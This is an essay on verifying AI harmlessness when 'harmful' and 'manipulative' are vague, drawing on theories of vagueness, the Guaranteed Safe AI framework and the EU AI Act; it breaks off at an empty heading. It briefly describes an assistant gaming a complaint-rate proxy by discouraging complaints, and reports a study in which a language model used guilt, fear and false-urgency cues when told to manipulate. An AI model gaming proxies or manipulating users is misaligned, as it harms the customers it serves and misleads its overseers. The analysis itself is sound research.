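# Verifying that an AI system does no harm when "harmful" is vague: fuzzy logic, supervaluationism, degree semantics and epistemicism

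## What "harmful" leaves open and what a proof requires

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property. Engineers have used it on aircraft controllers and on robots that must not collide with anything, and some AI researchers now want to prove in the same way that an AI system does no harm. The method works on properties that are true or false of each thing the system might do. "Touches the wall" is such a property once someone has fixed what counts as the wall, but "is harmful" may not be. Some messages from a chatbot are plainly harmful and many plainly are not, but a fluent speaker who knows all the facts would still hesitate over others.

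Philosophers and linguists call words like "harmful" vague. They have several theories of how such words work, and the theories differ on what a proof of "this system never does anything harmful" would establish.

### Borderline cases

A vague predicate has no evident sharp boundary and has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. "Tall", "bald" and "child" are the standard examples, and "harmful" and "manipulative" behave in the same way. For example, an AI assistant in a savings app might write to customers about their money. A message that tricks a customer into sending away her rent is harmful, while a reminder that a standing order goes out on Friday is not. A message that presses her, a little too warmly, to lock up money she may need in the spring is hard to classify, even on a second look.

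Since harm comes in degrees, one can place messages on a scale from 0 (no harm at all) to 1 (as harmful as a message can be) and call a message's position its degree of harm. The missing boundary then produces an old puzzle, the sorites argument, named after the Greek word for a heap:

1. A message with a degree of harm of 0 is not harmful.
2. If a message is not harmful, a message whose degree of harm is 0.01 higher is not harmful either.
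3. Therefore a message with a degree of harm of 1 is not harmful.

Applying line 2 a hundred times leads from the true first line to the absurd third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* gives the same argument for "child", adding one day at a time to reach the conclusion that a person 36,500 days old is a child. Line 2 is the obvious premise to reject, but in classical logic, rejecting it means accepting that somewhere on the scale, of two messages a hundredth apart, one is harmful and the other is not. Most people find that about as hard to believe as the conclusion.

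A rule's author can remove ambiguity, but not vagueness, by saying which meaning she intended. Suppose the app's rulebook forbids messages that act against the customer's "interest", which could mean the customer's advantage or the interest on the customer's deposits. The rule's author can tell the programmers that she meant "advantage", but some messages will still be borderline cases of acting against the customer's advantage.

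The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes relative borderline cases, which some further method would settle, from absolute ones, which no possible inquiry could settle. A boy may look borderline obese until his mother calculates his body mass index, and a message about locking up money may look borderline harmful until the bank checks whether the customer has other savings. Other cases stay borderline even with full information. Williams, in *Vagueness*, a chapter for the *Routledge Companion to Philosophy of Language*, observes that someone can know the number and distribution of a man's hairs and still be puzzled over whether he is bald. Similarly, a verifier with a perfect model of the customer and her finances would still be puzzled over whether some messages are harmful.

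A proof can use an announced threshold for "harmful", say 0.50, and there may be good reasons to choose one. The proof then covers messages at 0.50 or above. It is a separate claim that these are the harmful messages, and announcing the threshold does not make that claim true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it.

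### What a verifier does

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the work among three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A verifier tries to prove that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For the savings assistant, the world model would have to cover which messages the assistant can write in which situations and, if harm depends on consequences, what customers then do with their money.

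In the notation of Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies on verifying agents built on language models, a plan is a finite sequence of actions π = (a₁, …, aₙ), a safety property is a logical formula φ, and the task is to determine whether π ⊨ φ, that is, whether the plan satisfies the property. The basic property for present purposes is "always not harmful". In temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of events, one writes it

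G ¬harmful

where G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". A trajectory, the whole sequence of an agent's actions and their results, satisfies the formula if "harmful" is false of every step in it. A system satisfies the formula if every trajectory that the model allows does so. When the model has finitely many states, the verifier can in principle search them all. Otherwise it needs an argument by induction: the first step is not harmful, and from any state the system can reach, neither is the next. Either way the formula bottoms out in the single word "harmful", and the definitions assume that the word comes out true or false at each step.

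Logicians call a verification method sound if it never certifies a system that violates the property, and complete if it certifies every system that satisfies it. A method that rejects every system is sound but useless. Certifying every system is complete but worse than useless, because it means certifying the harmful ones too. Safety requires soundness, even though an incomplete method will fail to certify some harmless systems.

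Verification also has a limit unrelated to vagueness. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers guardrails, which are programs that decide which of an agent's programs may run on a computer. It shows that no algorithmic guardrail is both sound and complete for a non-trivial set of dangerous programs, because such a guardrail could be turned into a procedure for deciding which programs are dangerous, and no such procedure exists. A finite blacklist is not even sound, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs and the list must omit some. The result concerns arbitrary programs, so it does not apply to an assistant that picks from a fixed stock of messages according to a finite set of rules, where a verifier can check every case.

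Vagueness is a problem even for that small assistant. Both standards refer to systems that "violate" or "satisfy" the property, and *Pandora's Toolbox* likewise starts from a set whose members are settled, however hard they are to detect. If the assistant's worst message is a borderline case of "harmful", it is unclear whether a method makes a mistake by certifying the assistant, and more computing power would not resolve this.

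*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as giving a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". One of those assumptions is that the formula means what its author wanted. The report adds that current methods do not allow strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the whole field. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language were semantically correct, even though the intended meaning was precise enough for a grader to check each translation against it. "Harmful" is harder to translate because it has borderline cases. A faithful translation would have to preserve them, and an ordinary true-or-false formula cannot represent them.

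### Harm in the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but that requires extracting its beliefs from a black box. They add that harm is "a vague predicate", because there are edge cases in which it is controversial whether a person has come to harm.

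One way to avoid defining "harmful" is to use a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure and usually goes along with harm. For the savings app, it might be the rate of customer complaints. But proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. An assistant under pressure to keep complaints low may learn to write messages that discourage complaining. A safer approach is to look for "conservative" predicates, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety. If everything that satisfies the predicate *P* is clearly not harmful, then a proof of "always *P*" is also a proof of "always not harmful", and nobody has to find the boundary of "harmful". The method is incomplete, because it also rejects harmless behaviour that doesn't satisfy *P*.

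How much this rules out depends on *P*. The examples in the 2024 paper are extreme, such as requiring that the AI have no incentive to influence any part of the external world. A savings assistant exists to influence what people do with their money, so this predicate would rule it out. A predicate closer to the borderline region would reject far less, but writing one requires knowing roughly where that region begins.

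An appendix to the paper defines harm. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the context supplies a default utility, the level one would normally expect. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one. Suppose a message leaves a customer at 0.50 and silence would have left her at 0.70. The message harmed her if the default is 0.60 but not if it is 0.45, even though silence would have left her 0.20 better off in both cases. The definition gives a definite answer once the utilities and the default are fixed, but which default is normal for a savings customer is about as vague as "harmful" was. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point.

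Their most general definition of a specification is less tied to truth and falsity. It is a function that assigns a value from 0 to 1 to each pair of a policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model, and the system passes if the verifier's result lies in a permissible set. This leaves formal room for cases between true and false, but it doesn't settle what a value of 0.5 means. It could be a probability of harm, a degree of harm, or the degree to which "this is harmful" is true, and these require different calculations. The permissible set also has a sharp boundary, as any threshold does.

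Later work by people from the same group has mostly left the definition of harm to whoever uses the method. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 paper, takes this approach with Richardson and colleagues in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They assume no mathematical definition of harm and let the designer name an event *H* that either occurs or does not. Their guardrail withholds an output if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the estimated log-odds of *H* (the logarithm of its odds) by at least a set amount. The designer can describe *H* in natural language, and the predictor should allow for several readings of the description, so that a hazardous reading counts towards withholding the output.

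This is a sensible precaution against misreading the designer, who presumably had one of the readings in mind. But it may not deal with borderline cases. A designer shown a borderline message may have no verdict for the predictor to recover, and the framework treats each statement that gets a probability as true or false. Bengio and colleagues say that choosing the right *H* is a very difficult normative question, which they do not resolve. In one of their examples, *H* is a severe mental-health harm to *N* initially healthy users. "Severe" is still vague even after the designer fills in *N*.

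Nora Ammann, another co-author, now directs Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann gives the example of a specification that sets an upper bound on the probability of a "harmful outcome" relative to doing nothing. She expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications as proof search takes fewer resources, and wants the people affected to deliberate over which risks are acceptable, which addresses who should draw the line. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as his leading candidate for a demonstration. He cited the pace of AI progress and the need for early impact, but it also helps that a firewall's properties are much easier to state exactly than harm is.

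### Four messages and five thresholds

Suppose the savings assistant can send four messages. Message A suggests a modest monthly transfer that may leave the customer slightly short of money. Message B urges her to move money into an account with a charge for early withdrawal and mentions the charge only in the last line. Message C does the same and adds that the offer ends tonight, though the bank renews it every week. Message D falsely tells her that she will lose her savings unless she transfers everything, including her rent money, within the hour. Let their degrees of harm be 0.20, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.90.

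A message is harmful if its degree of harm is at least the threshold. Each choice of threshold gives a precisification of "harmful", which is one way of making the word precise. A precisification is admissible if it respects all the clear cases and the meaning of the word. A threshold of 0.10 is not admissible because it would make the mild suggestion in A harmful, and neither is 0.95, because the lie in D would not count as harmful. Suppose the admissible thresholds are 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60.

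| Message | Degree of harm | Harmful at threshold | Not harmful at threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | none | all five |
| B | 0.45 | 0.40, 0.45 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.90 | all five | none |

A is clearly not harmful and D clearly is. B is harmful under two of the thresholds and C under four, so both are borderline. Wherever the threshold lies, an assistant that can only send A satisfies "always not harmful", and one that can send D violates it. An assistant that can send A and B satisfies the property under three thresholds and violates it under two. The verifier can easily compute these results, but they don't settle whether it should certify this last assistant. The theories of vagueness disagree about that because they disagree about B.

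According to supervaluationism, a sentence is true only if it is supertrue, that is, true under every admissible precisification, and false only if it is false under every one, so "B is harmful" is neither true nor false. In fuzzy logic, the sentence has a degree of truth between 0 and 1, which is a different quantity from B's degree of harm, even if both are measured on that interval. Epistemicists hold that "harmful" has one sharp threshold and that nobody can know exactly where it is, so B is either harmful or not, but we cannot find out which.

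Degree semantics, a theory from linguistics, treats an adjective such as "tall" or "harmful" as relating a thing to a degree on a scale, and explains how the context in which someone uses the word sets the threshold. This is a different question from what it is for B to be borderline, so the theory can be combined with any of the three accounts of that. In a related proposal that Williams summarises, the philosopher Delia Graff Fara keeps classical logic and takes "red" to mean something like "significantly redder than is typical", where what counts as significant shifts with the speaker's interests and attention. If "harmful" works like that, a bank's compliance officer and its marketing department could apply different thresholds to message B without either of them misusing the word.

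## Telling an unclear boundary from a dispute about the concept

The table of messages A to D assumes that everyone ranks the messages in the same order and disagrees only about where "harmful" begins. In many arguments over such words, though, the two sides want to measure different things, so moving the threshold will not settle the disagreement. Theories of vagueness are about unclear boundaries, so the person writing the specification should check that her problem is an unclear boundary before choosing one of these theories.

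Suppose the bank's compliance officer counts a message as harmful from 0.45 and its marketing director from 0.60. The officer calls B, C and D harmful, and the director only D. Everything on the director's list is also on the officer's, and this is no accident. If d(x) is the degree of harm of message x, and t₁ is a lower threshold than t₂, then

{x : d(x) ≥ t₂} ⊆ {x : d(x) ≥ t₁}

because whatever reaches the higher threshold also reaches the lower one. So if each of two people condemns a message that the other lets pass, they cannot be applying different thresholds to the same scale. One of them may have made a slip or got the facts wrong, which a large set of judgments can help to rule out. Otherwise they are measuring different things.

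The check works in only one direction, since people with different ideas of harm may happen to produce nested lists. Asking for reasons also helps. "That one is bad, but not bad enough" suggests a shared scale. "That one is fine, because she could see exactly what it was doing" suggests that the speaker has a theory of what makes a message bad, and someone else may have a different one.

### Contested concepts and open texture

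The philosopher W. B. Gallie described disputes of this deeper kind in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). His examples included art, democracy and social justice. People argue about what these really are, with good arguments on several sides, and the arguing doesn't stop when they notice that they use the word differently. Gallie gave seven conditions for such a concept:

1. It is appraisive, meaning that it credits something with a valued achievement.
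2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can describe the whole in rival ways, depending on how they rank the parts.
4. The concept is open to revision as circumstances change, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the concept, and maintains its own use against theirs.
6. All sides trace the concept back to an exemplar whose authority they accept.
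7. The competition between them plausibly helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

Gallie needed the last two conditions to distinguish a dispute about one concept from a confusion in which people use one word for unrelated things. "Manipulative" fits his list imperfectly. People use it to condemn rather than praise, though one could instead discuss its opposite, influence that respects a person. It has standard examples, such as fraud, but no exemplar with the authority Gallie had in mind.

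In *Vagueness in Law and Language* (1994), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron distinguished vagueness from contestability. A word is vague if it has borderline cases. It is contestable if two rival explanations of its meaning are both plausible, it carries evaluative force, and people have as a result used it to express rival standards. "Manipulative" is clearly contestable in this sense. A word can be both vague and contestable, and most of the words that interest a safety engineer probably are.

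Open texture is a further source of doubt. Friedrich Waismann introduced the term in *Verifiability* (1945), using the example of a creature that is like a cat in every way until it grows to a gigantic size. "Cat" may have no borderline cases at present, but the rules for using the word do not cover everything that could turn up. Waismann called open texture something like the possibility of vagueness, and thought that more accurate rules could remedy vagueness but never close every gap of this kind. For instance, the savings app's rulebook may cover every message that a customer reads, but customers may then start letting their own AI agents read the messages for them. The people who wrote the rulebook never considered whether one can manipulate a customer through her software.

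H. L. A. Hart brought the term into legal philosophy in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In his example, a rule against vehicles in the park has a core of settled meaning, which covers cars, and a penumbra of doubt, which includes bicycles, toy cars and a tank on a war memorial. The doubts in the penumbra are of different kinds. One might call a bicycle a borderline vehicle, but the doubt about the tank is mostly about what the rule is for. Someone who learns only that a case is "in the penumbra" therefore still has to run the check to find out which kind of doubt it raises.

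### Four accounts of manipulation

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, notes that definitions of manipulation differ between medicine, politics and law and remain contested. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, reviews the main philosophical accounts, and four of them are enough to show the problem:

- On the hidden-influence account, manipulation is influence of which the target is not, or could not easily be, aware.
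- On the bypassing account, it is influence that gets around a person's reason, commonly understood as her conscious deliberation.
- On the trickery account, which the philosopher Robert Noggle developed, the manipulator intends to make someone violate a norm of belief, desire or emotion, for example by believing something false.
- On the indifference account, which is Klenk's own, the manipulator wants the influence to work, and the choice of means isn't explained by an aim of revealing reasons to the target.

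To compare them, suppose the savings assistant has a fifth message, E. It tells the customer that she promised her daughter a holiday and ought to be ashamed of letting her down again, so she should transfer some money now. Nobody at the bank wrote E to trick anyone. Software tried many wordings and kept this one because it got customers to transfer the most money. Message B, by contrast, was written by a copywriter who put the withdrawal charge in the last line so that customers would overlook it. Suppose also that staff wrote C and D to mislead, and that B and E cost the customer the same amount, so they do not differ in harm.

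| Account | A: modest suggestion | B: charge in last line | C: false deadline | D: false alarm | E: open appeal to guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Bypassing | yes, if she follows it on trust | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Trickery | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Indifference | yes, if chosen only to raise deposits | yes | yes | yes | yes |

B is manipulative under the hidden-influence account but E is not, because the customer can see that E is meant to make her feel guilty. Under the bypassing account, as commonly read, E is manipulative but B is not, because a reader of B does think the offer over, though she may miss one of the facts. Since each account rules out a message that the other allows, the earlier check shows that no pair of thresholds on a single scale of manipulativeness can reproduce both sets of verdicts.

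The accounts remain rivals partly because each has counterexamples. Two cases count against the hidden-influence account. Klenk mentions an estate agent who bakes cookies before a viewing. Buyers may know exactly why the house smells good, and the smell may still influence them. Victims of a "roach motel", a service that is easy to join and tiresome to cancel, are also often fully aware of what is happening. The bypassing account leaves out charm and peer pressure and wrongly includes testimony, since people often accept what a credible source tells them without deliberating. The trickery account does not easily cover messages like E, in which a company uses manipulative wording that no one intended as a trick.

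The trickery and indifference accounts also make the verdict depend on how a message came about. Klenk's example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. A verifier cannot check such a property from the text of the assistant's messages alone. Its model of the system would also have to include the procedure that selected the messages and its aim.

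### Fixing a working definition

Anyone measuring manipulation must choose a definition. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define it as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason, either by exploiting biases or by misrepresenting information. They distinguish process harm, which manipulation always does because it disregards the person's deliberation, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the person changes their mind and is worse off for it.

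To count manipulation, the researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They tested a language model on 499 responses labelled by people, then used it to judge whether each response contained any of the cues. The experiments studied Gemini 3 Pro, and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either talked to it or, as a control, read information cards.

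The researchers counted cues in the conversations about public policy. There, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one cue when it had been told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had been given only a covert goal and told not to deceive. A higher rate of cues did not consistently go with more success in changing people's minds. The researchers called their measure of success "persuasive" efficacy because a participant who changed her mind may have responded to a good argument.

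The list of cues gives a definite answer for all five messages. C, D and E each contain a cue, and A and B do not. This makes the list much easier to use than any of the four accounts, but using it means taking a side in the dispute about the concept. B passes, even though burying a charge comes close to misrepresenting information, which the written definition mentions. Akbulut and colleagues chose the eight cues on expert advice as the most important ones to track, which is reasonable for an experiment. But a proof that an assistant never uses any of them would cover only those eight cues, and a defender of the hidden-influence account could accept the proof and still call the assistant manipulative.

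### Requiring every account to agree

A cautious engineer could avoid choosing between accounts of manipulation by calling a message manipulative only if it is manipulative on every account, and non-manipulative only if it is manipulative on none. Supervaluationists propose this rule for precisifications that share a scale, and it is a serious option there. It works much less well for rival accounts of a concept.

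The lowest and highest admissible thresholds fix the ends of the unsettled region. If they are 0.40 and 0.60, adding a hundred more thresholds between them unsettles no new cases. Rival accounts of manipulation do not nest like this, so each new one can unsettle cases on which the earlier ones agreed. If each account classed half of all messages as manipulative, independently of the others, four accounts would agree on one message in eight and ten accounts on about one in five hundred. Real accounts agree more often than that, because philosophers test them on the same standard examples. But in the table above, only C and D, the two messages that involve lies, are manipulative on every account, and none of the five is non-manipulative on every account. Even A is manipulative on at least one account if the customer follows the suggestion on trust, or if the software chose it only to raise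 deposits.

On a shared scale, "C is more harmful than B" is true wherever the threshold is set. But the four accounts give no common answer to whether E is more manipulative than B, so a specification cannot fall back on ranking the messages either.

Some researchers accept a wide definition of manipulation for the sake of safety. Klenk discusses a 2021 proposal by Kenton and colleagues, who count influence as manipulation if it bypasses rationality, involves trickery or applies pressure. They reason that a design that avoids more things is safer, though they admit that the definition may be "too wide-ranging". It would serve as a conservative predicate in the sense of Dalrymple and colleagues, because influence that meets none of the three conditions is probably not manipulative. But it also has the false positives of all three accounts. For example, a savings assistant that may never rely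 on a customer's trust cannot usefully tell her that a standing order goes out on Friday.

It seems better to choose one account, give the reasons, and name it in the certificate. Some vagueness remains, but it is easier to manage. The hidden-influence account, for example, depends on whether the customer could "easily" become aware of the influence. "Easily" has borderline cases, but people who have agreed on the account can at least look for a common scale of how easy it is to become aware.

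### The wording of the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, combines an unclear boundary with a disputed concept. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of "materially distorting" people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and if that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm".

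The AI Act does not define significant harm. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains it as significant adverse impacts on health or on financial and economic interests, which repeats the word "significant". It then lists factors to consider, namely the harm's severity, context, cumulative effects, scale, intensity, duration and reversibility, and the vulnerability of the affected people. Bruises usually don't count as significant harm, injuries usually do, and everything in between needs a case-by-case assessment. "Significant" is mostly vague in the ordinary sense, since people who disagree about whether a harm is significant could often agree which of two harms is worse. They may still disagree about how to weigh severity against scale.

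"Materially distorting" is harder to classify. The Commission says that the influence must go beyond "minor or negligible" effects, which is a matter of degree. It must also go beyond lawful persuasion and undermine a person's autonomy, and the four accounts differ on what undermines autonomy. The Act gives no single answer, since its ban covers both subliminal techniques, which are hidden by definition, and techniques that people notice but cannot resist. The guidelines suggest asking how an "average" individual in the targeted group would respond, or a specific individual where messages are highly personalised. The average person is a concept from consumer law, where the test isn't statistical, so an engineer cannot simply replace it with the percentage of customers who change their minds. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the conditions as a high threshold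 with "some highly subjective elements".

When a prohibition applies only if several conditions all hold, a verifier can show compliance by proving that one of them never holds. If the savings assistant can move only a few euros in total, and the customer can take them back at any time, this is plausibly a clear case of insignificant harm, so nobody needs to decide whether message E is manipulative. The limit would have to apply to the total because of the reference to cumulative effects.

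But an assistant that provably complies with the Act may still manipulate people. The Commission wants the Act's prohibitions interpreted narrowly because they carry its highest fines, so borderline cases will tend to be permitted. A safety specification would normally prohibit them. Akbulut and colleagues also use a lower threshold than "significant harm", partly because it would be unethical to inflict such harm on experimental participants.

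The law has changed since the Commission published its 2025 guidelines. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus keep the Act's main provisions and add prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the guidelines do not cover these prohibitions. One of them, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), bans systems that generate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. Whether the ban applies depends on what the material shows and whether the person agreed, not on how much harm follows. "Realistic" and "identifiable" also have borderline cases, but people are much more likely to share a scale for them than for harm.

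### Do AI policies mirror theories of vagueness?

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that the main positions in AI policy correspond to positions on vagueness. They connect epistemicism with the project of learning human preferences from behaviour, since in both cases, they suggest, an answer exists and more information may reveal it. They connect "ontic incomparabilism", the view that the world itself supplies no boundary, with value pluralism and with activists who refuse some systems outright. They connect "semantic indeterminism", the view that communities fix their own boundaries, with fairness research, where many definitions coexist and designers aim for equitable outcomes. They argue that each position captures only part of the problem and that mathematical formalism cannot replace deliberation among the people affected.

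The parallels are suggestive, but they do not hold up well. Epistemicists typically say that nobody can find out where the sharp boundary lies, so their view gives little support to a programme of learning it from data. Dobbe and colleagues also link epistemicism to complete preferences, which would require a sharp boundary for "harmful" to imply that any two harms can be ranked against each other. It does not imply this, because one could consistently believe that every message either is or isn't harmful and that some harms are incomparable. Nor does refusal follow from the absence of a boundary, since people trade in sand even though there may be no fact about which grain turns a collection into a heap.

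The main problem is that Dobbe and colleagues use "vagueness" for the lack of unifying categories for deciding whether a system is safe, and most of their cases are contested in Waldron's sense. For example, researchers who define fairness as equal error rates disagree with those who define it as equal treatment of similar individuals about what fairness is, rather than where its cut-off lies. The philosopher Ruth Chang, from whom the paper takes its idea of a hard choice, argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that hard choices are not borderline cases. An arbitrary decision, such as a coin toss, can reasonably settle a borderline case, but it would leave something important unresolved in a hard choice. Her argument suggests a second check for the savings app, which is whether a coin toss could reasonably settle the disagreement. The compliance officer and the marketing director might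 accept one between thresholds of 0.45 and 0.50, but a defender of the hidden-influence account would be wrong to accept one over whether open appeals to guilt are manipulative.

The paper's practical conclusion is much stronger if "vague" is read as "contested". People who share a scale of harm can make some progress by collecting judgments and choosing a cut-off. Otherwise, they have to argue about the concept, and the specification should record who decided and why.

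### Settling a term by rulings

Courts apply contested words every day, even though philosophers disagree about what those words mean. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose a legal AI system that relies on this. A language model translates the law into a formal language, and a small, separate program checks the result. For calculations such as deadlines, the checker can prove that the answer follows from the rules as formalised. For open-textured terms, it can check only the structure of an argument, such as whether it addresses all five factors of a constitutional test in the right order. But Heydari and Leowald argue that the share of open-textured questions shrinks over time, because every ruling settles how a term applies to a class of facts.

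The mechanism comes from the philosopher John Horty, who describes precedents as rankings of reasons. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle in Hart's park because its speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. The court has ranked danger above recreation. A later court must then count a motorised scooter as a vehicle, since the same two reasons apply. It must not count a child's tricycle as one, since only the weaker reason, recreation, applies. No court has weighed an ambulance's use in emergencies, so the court may decide that case either way, and its decision extends the ranking.

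The same method would work for message E. Suppose a court rules it manipulative because software selected it purely for its effect, and holds that this reason outweighs the customer's ability to see how it worked. An equally open appeal to fear, selected in the same way, is then manipulative too. A frightening but accurate warning about fraud raises a new reason, and the rulings leave it open. A verifier could sort the assistant's messages by whether the rulings require calling them manipulative, forbid it, or leave the question open, and certify the assistant only if the rulings forbid it for every message. The verifier could also use a finite search to check that the rulings are consistent, meaning that no two opposing reasons each outweigh the other.

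This is a good answer to the worry that nothing about a contested word is determinate, because it gives the verifier something definite to prove without requiring anyone to change her mind about what manipulation is. But it needs a body of rulings, and the ban in Article 5(1)(a) is less than two years old. The Commission's guidelines cannot replace rulings because they are not binding. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), authoritative interpretation belongs to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Waismann's point also gives reason to doubt that the open cases will steadily run out, since AI systems keep producing new kinds of influence, and these may raise new reasons faster than courts can rank them.

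Rulings can also change. Heydari and Leowald mention a dispute over whether a dredge was a "vessel". An American court of appeals considered the question settled because an earlier decision had held that a similar platform was not a vessel. In 2005 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision and held that the dredge was a vessel. A certificate that relies on rulings should therefore state which ones it used and on what date, and someone has to repeat the proof when a court overturns one of them.

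## Finding the scale and the threshold behind "harmful"

People who share a scale of harm still have to decide where on it "harmful" begins. Linguists have found that some ordinary adjectives apply from a context-dependent point in the middle of a scale, while others apply from one end. A verifier needs to know which kind "harmful" is, because that settles whether a message that does very little harm violates "always not harmful".

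### Degrees and standards

Degree semantics is a family of linguistic theories about gradable adjectives, which allow comparisons such as "taller" or "more harmful". Each adjective has a measure function that assigns things a degree on a scale. "Tall" assigns people their heights, and "harmful" would assign messages their degrees of harm. "C is more harmful than B" is true if C has the higher degree.

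The plain form, as in "C is harmful", doesn't mention a degree. Kennedy and McNally (2005), in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, assume that an unpronounced element called *pos* (for "positive form") connects the adjective to a standard. With K for the comparison class, the kind of thing under discussion, their formula is

pos(G)(x) is true if and only if ∃d [standard(d)(G)(K) ∧ G(d)(x)]

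In words, x has the property G to some degree d, and d meets the standard for G among things of kind K. If the standard is a cut-off point, the formula for "harmful" becomes

x is harmful if and only if d(x) ≥ t(K)

where d(x) is the degree of harm of x and t(K) is the threshold for that comparison class. Kennedy and McNally's example is NASA's Mars Pathfinder mission, which cost less than comparable missions. "The Mars Pathfinder mission was expensive" is false in a conversation about space missions. It is true in a conversation about things called "Pathfinder", which include compasses and mountain bikes. The mission cost the same in both conversations, but the threshold was different.

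The simplified formula uses only the order of the degrees, so squaring every degree and threshold changes no verdict. For example, message B would move from 0.45 to about 0.20, and a threshold of 0.50 to 0.25. But squaring does affect sums. On the original numbers, sending B twice does as much harm as sending D once (0.90), and on the squared numbers only half as much. Soria-Ruiz (2021), in *Value and Scale*, investigates how much arithmetic an adjective supports by checking which phrases sound acceptable. "Much better" is fine, so distances on the scale of "good" are meaningful. "My neighborhood is 4x as safe as yours" sounds wrong, which suggests that the scale of "safe" has no fixed zero from which to calculate ratios. A specification that adds up degrees of harm therefore needs a justification for its numbers beyond the meaning of "harmful".

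Some critics would do without degrees altogether. Gaio (2009), in *A Granular Account for Gradable Adjectives*, objects that children learn to use "tall" without measuring anybody. In her model, one person is taller than another if the first counts as tall and the second does not when only those two are considered. One rule is that no other context may count the second as tall but not the first. Someone writing a specification can rank messages the same way, by asking people to compare two at a time without asking for a number.

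### Adjectives with a built-in standard

Kennedy and McNally represent degrees as numbers between 0 and 1 and distinguish four types of scale by which endpoints the scale includes. They test for these endpoints with modifiers such as "completely", "fully" and "100%", which pick out a maximum. Opposites like "full" and "empty" share a scale but order it in reverse, so the maximum for one is the minimum for the other.

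| Scale | Degrees | Example | Which word accepts "completely", "fully" or "100%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 < d < 1 | tall, short | neither |
| Lower closed | 0 ≤ d < 1 | bent, straight | straight |
| Upper closed | 0 < d ≤ 1 | pure, impure | pure |
| Closed | 0 ≤ d ≤ 1 | full, empty | both |

"Completely safe" is acceptable and "completely dangerous" is odd, so the scale of danger has a minimum at zero but no maximum. If harm works the same way, the upper limit of a 0-to-1 harm scale is a convenience for the verifier and not part of the meaning of "harmful".

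Adjectives whose threshold depends on the context, such as "tall", are called relative. Absolute adjectives take their standard from an endpoint. "Wet" has a minimum standard, since any moisture is enough, while "dry" has a maximum standard, since it requires the complete absence of moisture. If m is the measure function and S the scale, the conditions are

minimum standard: m(x) > min(S)

maximum standard: m(x) = max(S)

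On this account, absolute adjectives have no borderline cases, and the sorites argument fails for them. The first drop of water makes a dry towel wet, so the argument's premise that one drop never makes a difference is false.

Kennedy later explained these standards by a principle of interpretive economy, which Siu discusses in *‘Absolute’ Adjectives in Belief Contexts*. Under this principle, speakers should get as much of a sentence's truth conditions as possible from the conventional meanings of its words, and rely on context only for the rest. An adjective's scale is part of its conventional meaning, so if the scale has an endpoint, speakers use it as the standard. The scale for "tall" has no endpoint, so the threshold has to come from context.

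### Testing "harmful" and related words

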